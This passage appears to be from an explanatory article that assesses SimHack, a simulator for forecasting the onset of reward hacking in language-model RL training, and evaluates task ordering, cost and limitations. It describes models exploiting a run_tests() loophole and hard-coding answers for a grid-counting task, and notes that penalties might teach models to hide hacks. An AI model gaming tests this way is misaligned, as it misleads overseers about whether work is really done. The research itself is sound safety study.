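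Their easy runs also show why a single onset step can mislead. When they extended these runs from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rate on test problems changed only slightly, so the runs that had not hacked were probably not just slow. A forecast for such a recipe needs two parts, the chance that hacking ever takes over and the likely timing if it does. A median onset hides the first part whenever more than half of the runs hack. (The two groups' thresholds also differ. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, which could happen when only 30% of answers are hacks.)

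### Choosing a safer order

A developer can use the simulator to compare many task orders before starting a real run. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, simulated them, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the four that looked best. For comparison, they used a random order and three simple rules: easiest tasks first, most-hacked tasks first, and most-hacked tasks last.

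Hacking onset came 96.6% later on average with the four selected orders, so the model trained for almost twice as many steps before hacking dominated. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct answers without a hack, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 42%.

This delay is large, but the experiment doesn't show how much the simulator contributed to it. Deng and colleagues designed every candidate to delay hacking, and they report no real runs for the candidates the simulator rejected, which might have done nearly as well.

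The rank correlation between simulated and real onsets for these eight orders was 0.79, which is also weaker evidence than it appears. The selected orders consistently had later onsets than the simple ones. A simulator that predicted only this difference, and ranked the orders within each group of four at random, would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The result is therefore good evidence that SimHack can separate better orders from worse ones, but weak evidence that it can rank several good ones.

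Developers could also use the fitted numbers to identify particular tasks to inspect before a run. Deng and colleagues ranked tasks by how strongly a hack on each one increased hacking on the others. The top-ranked task was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the example hack returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Deng and colleagues did not retrain without the highly ranked tasks, so it is still unknown whether removing them would delay hacking.

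### Cost

The ten pilot runs took about 133 GPU-hours, which is less than three full runs of the larger model at about 49 GPU-hours each. Running all eight recipes five times each on the larger model would take nearly 2,000 GPU-hours. Simulating another recipe takes very little time on an ordinary processor, so the method saves more compute as a developer compares more recipes.

The 133 hours do not include sampling the larger starting model. At 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 tasks, that is about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as an average-length run generates at the default settings. Generating answers takes less compute than training on them, but if generation takes up half of a run's time, the sampling could use several hundred GPU-hours, more than the pilot runs. A developer needs to sample each starting model only once. Taking fewer samples would use fewer GPU-hours but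 make the estimates of rare hacks less reliable.

### A known exploit on the same tasks

Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes in advance and had a program to detect each one. SimHack can't be fitted without labels showing which answers are hacks, and ordinary training records don't contain them. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish a run in which every accepted answer is correct from one in which some are hacks using prompts, answers and rewards alone. That requires added information about correctness, such as the hidden tests used here. A developer who has a reliable detector for a loophole can often close it, so the forecasts are most useful when closing it is difficult or when penalizing detected hacks might teach the model to hide them.

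The pilot runs and the target runs also used the same tasks. The simulator fits separate parameters for each task, so it can't make predictions for a task that was absent from the pilots. Deng and colleagues mention an extension of Simfluence that handles new examples, but SimHack doesn't include one. They also didn't use pilot runs with one loophole to forecast runs with the other. All the error figures above come from the run_tests() loophole. They show one forecast for the runs with visible examples, and it was fitted to five small runs with that same loophole.

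The pilot runs must also produce hacks, which the smaller networks in Pan and colleagues' merging task never did. Qwen3-0.6B, however, found the same exploit as the model nearly seven times its size. A small model can more easily find an exploit that takes a few lines of code than one that requires an ability only the larger model has.

Very rare hacks are hard to forecast even when the pilots contain some, because 1,024 samples of a task can easily miss them. Soubki and colleagues found in a small simulated policy that a trait can't spread if no possible output has it, however well it would be rewarded. SimHack avoids this by replacing estimates of zero with a small positive rate, so the hack can appear in a simulated run. However, the timing then depends partly on a number the researchers chose.

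### Settings outside the test

Deng and colleagues report tests across changes in model size, task order, number of rollouts and learning rate. They kept the sampling temperature at 0.7 and the reward values fixed throughout, and did not vary a discount factor. Their data include runs with KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, but they report no forecast that uses runs at one coefficient to predict runs at the other.

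The simulated update contains no term for the KL penalty, so changing λ would not change the forecast unless the developer fitted new pilot runs. Multiplying all rewards by ten would not change it either, because the simulator normalizes rewards as GRPO does. A different temperature would change the starting rates, which the developer could measure again, but it might also change how training on one answer affects the rest. The safest way to use SimHack would be to run the pilots with the values of these settings planned for the larger run, and compare only recipes that share them.
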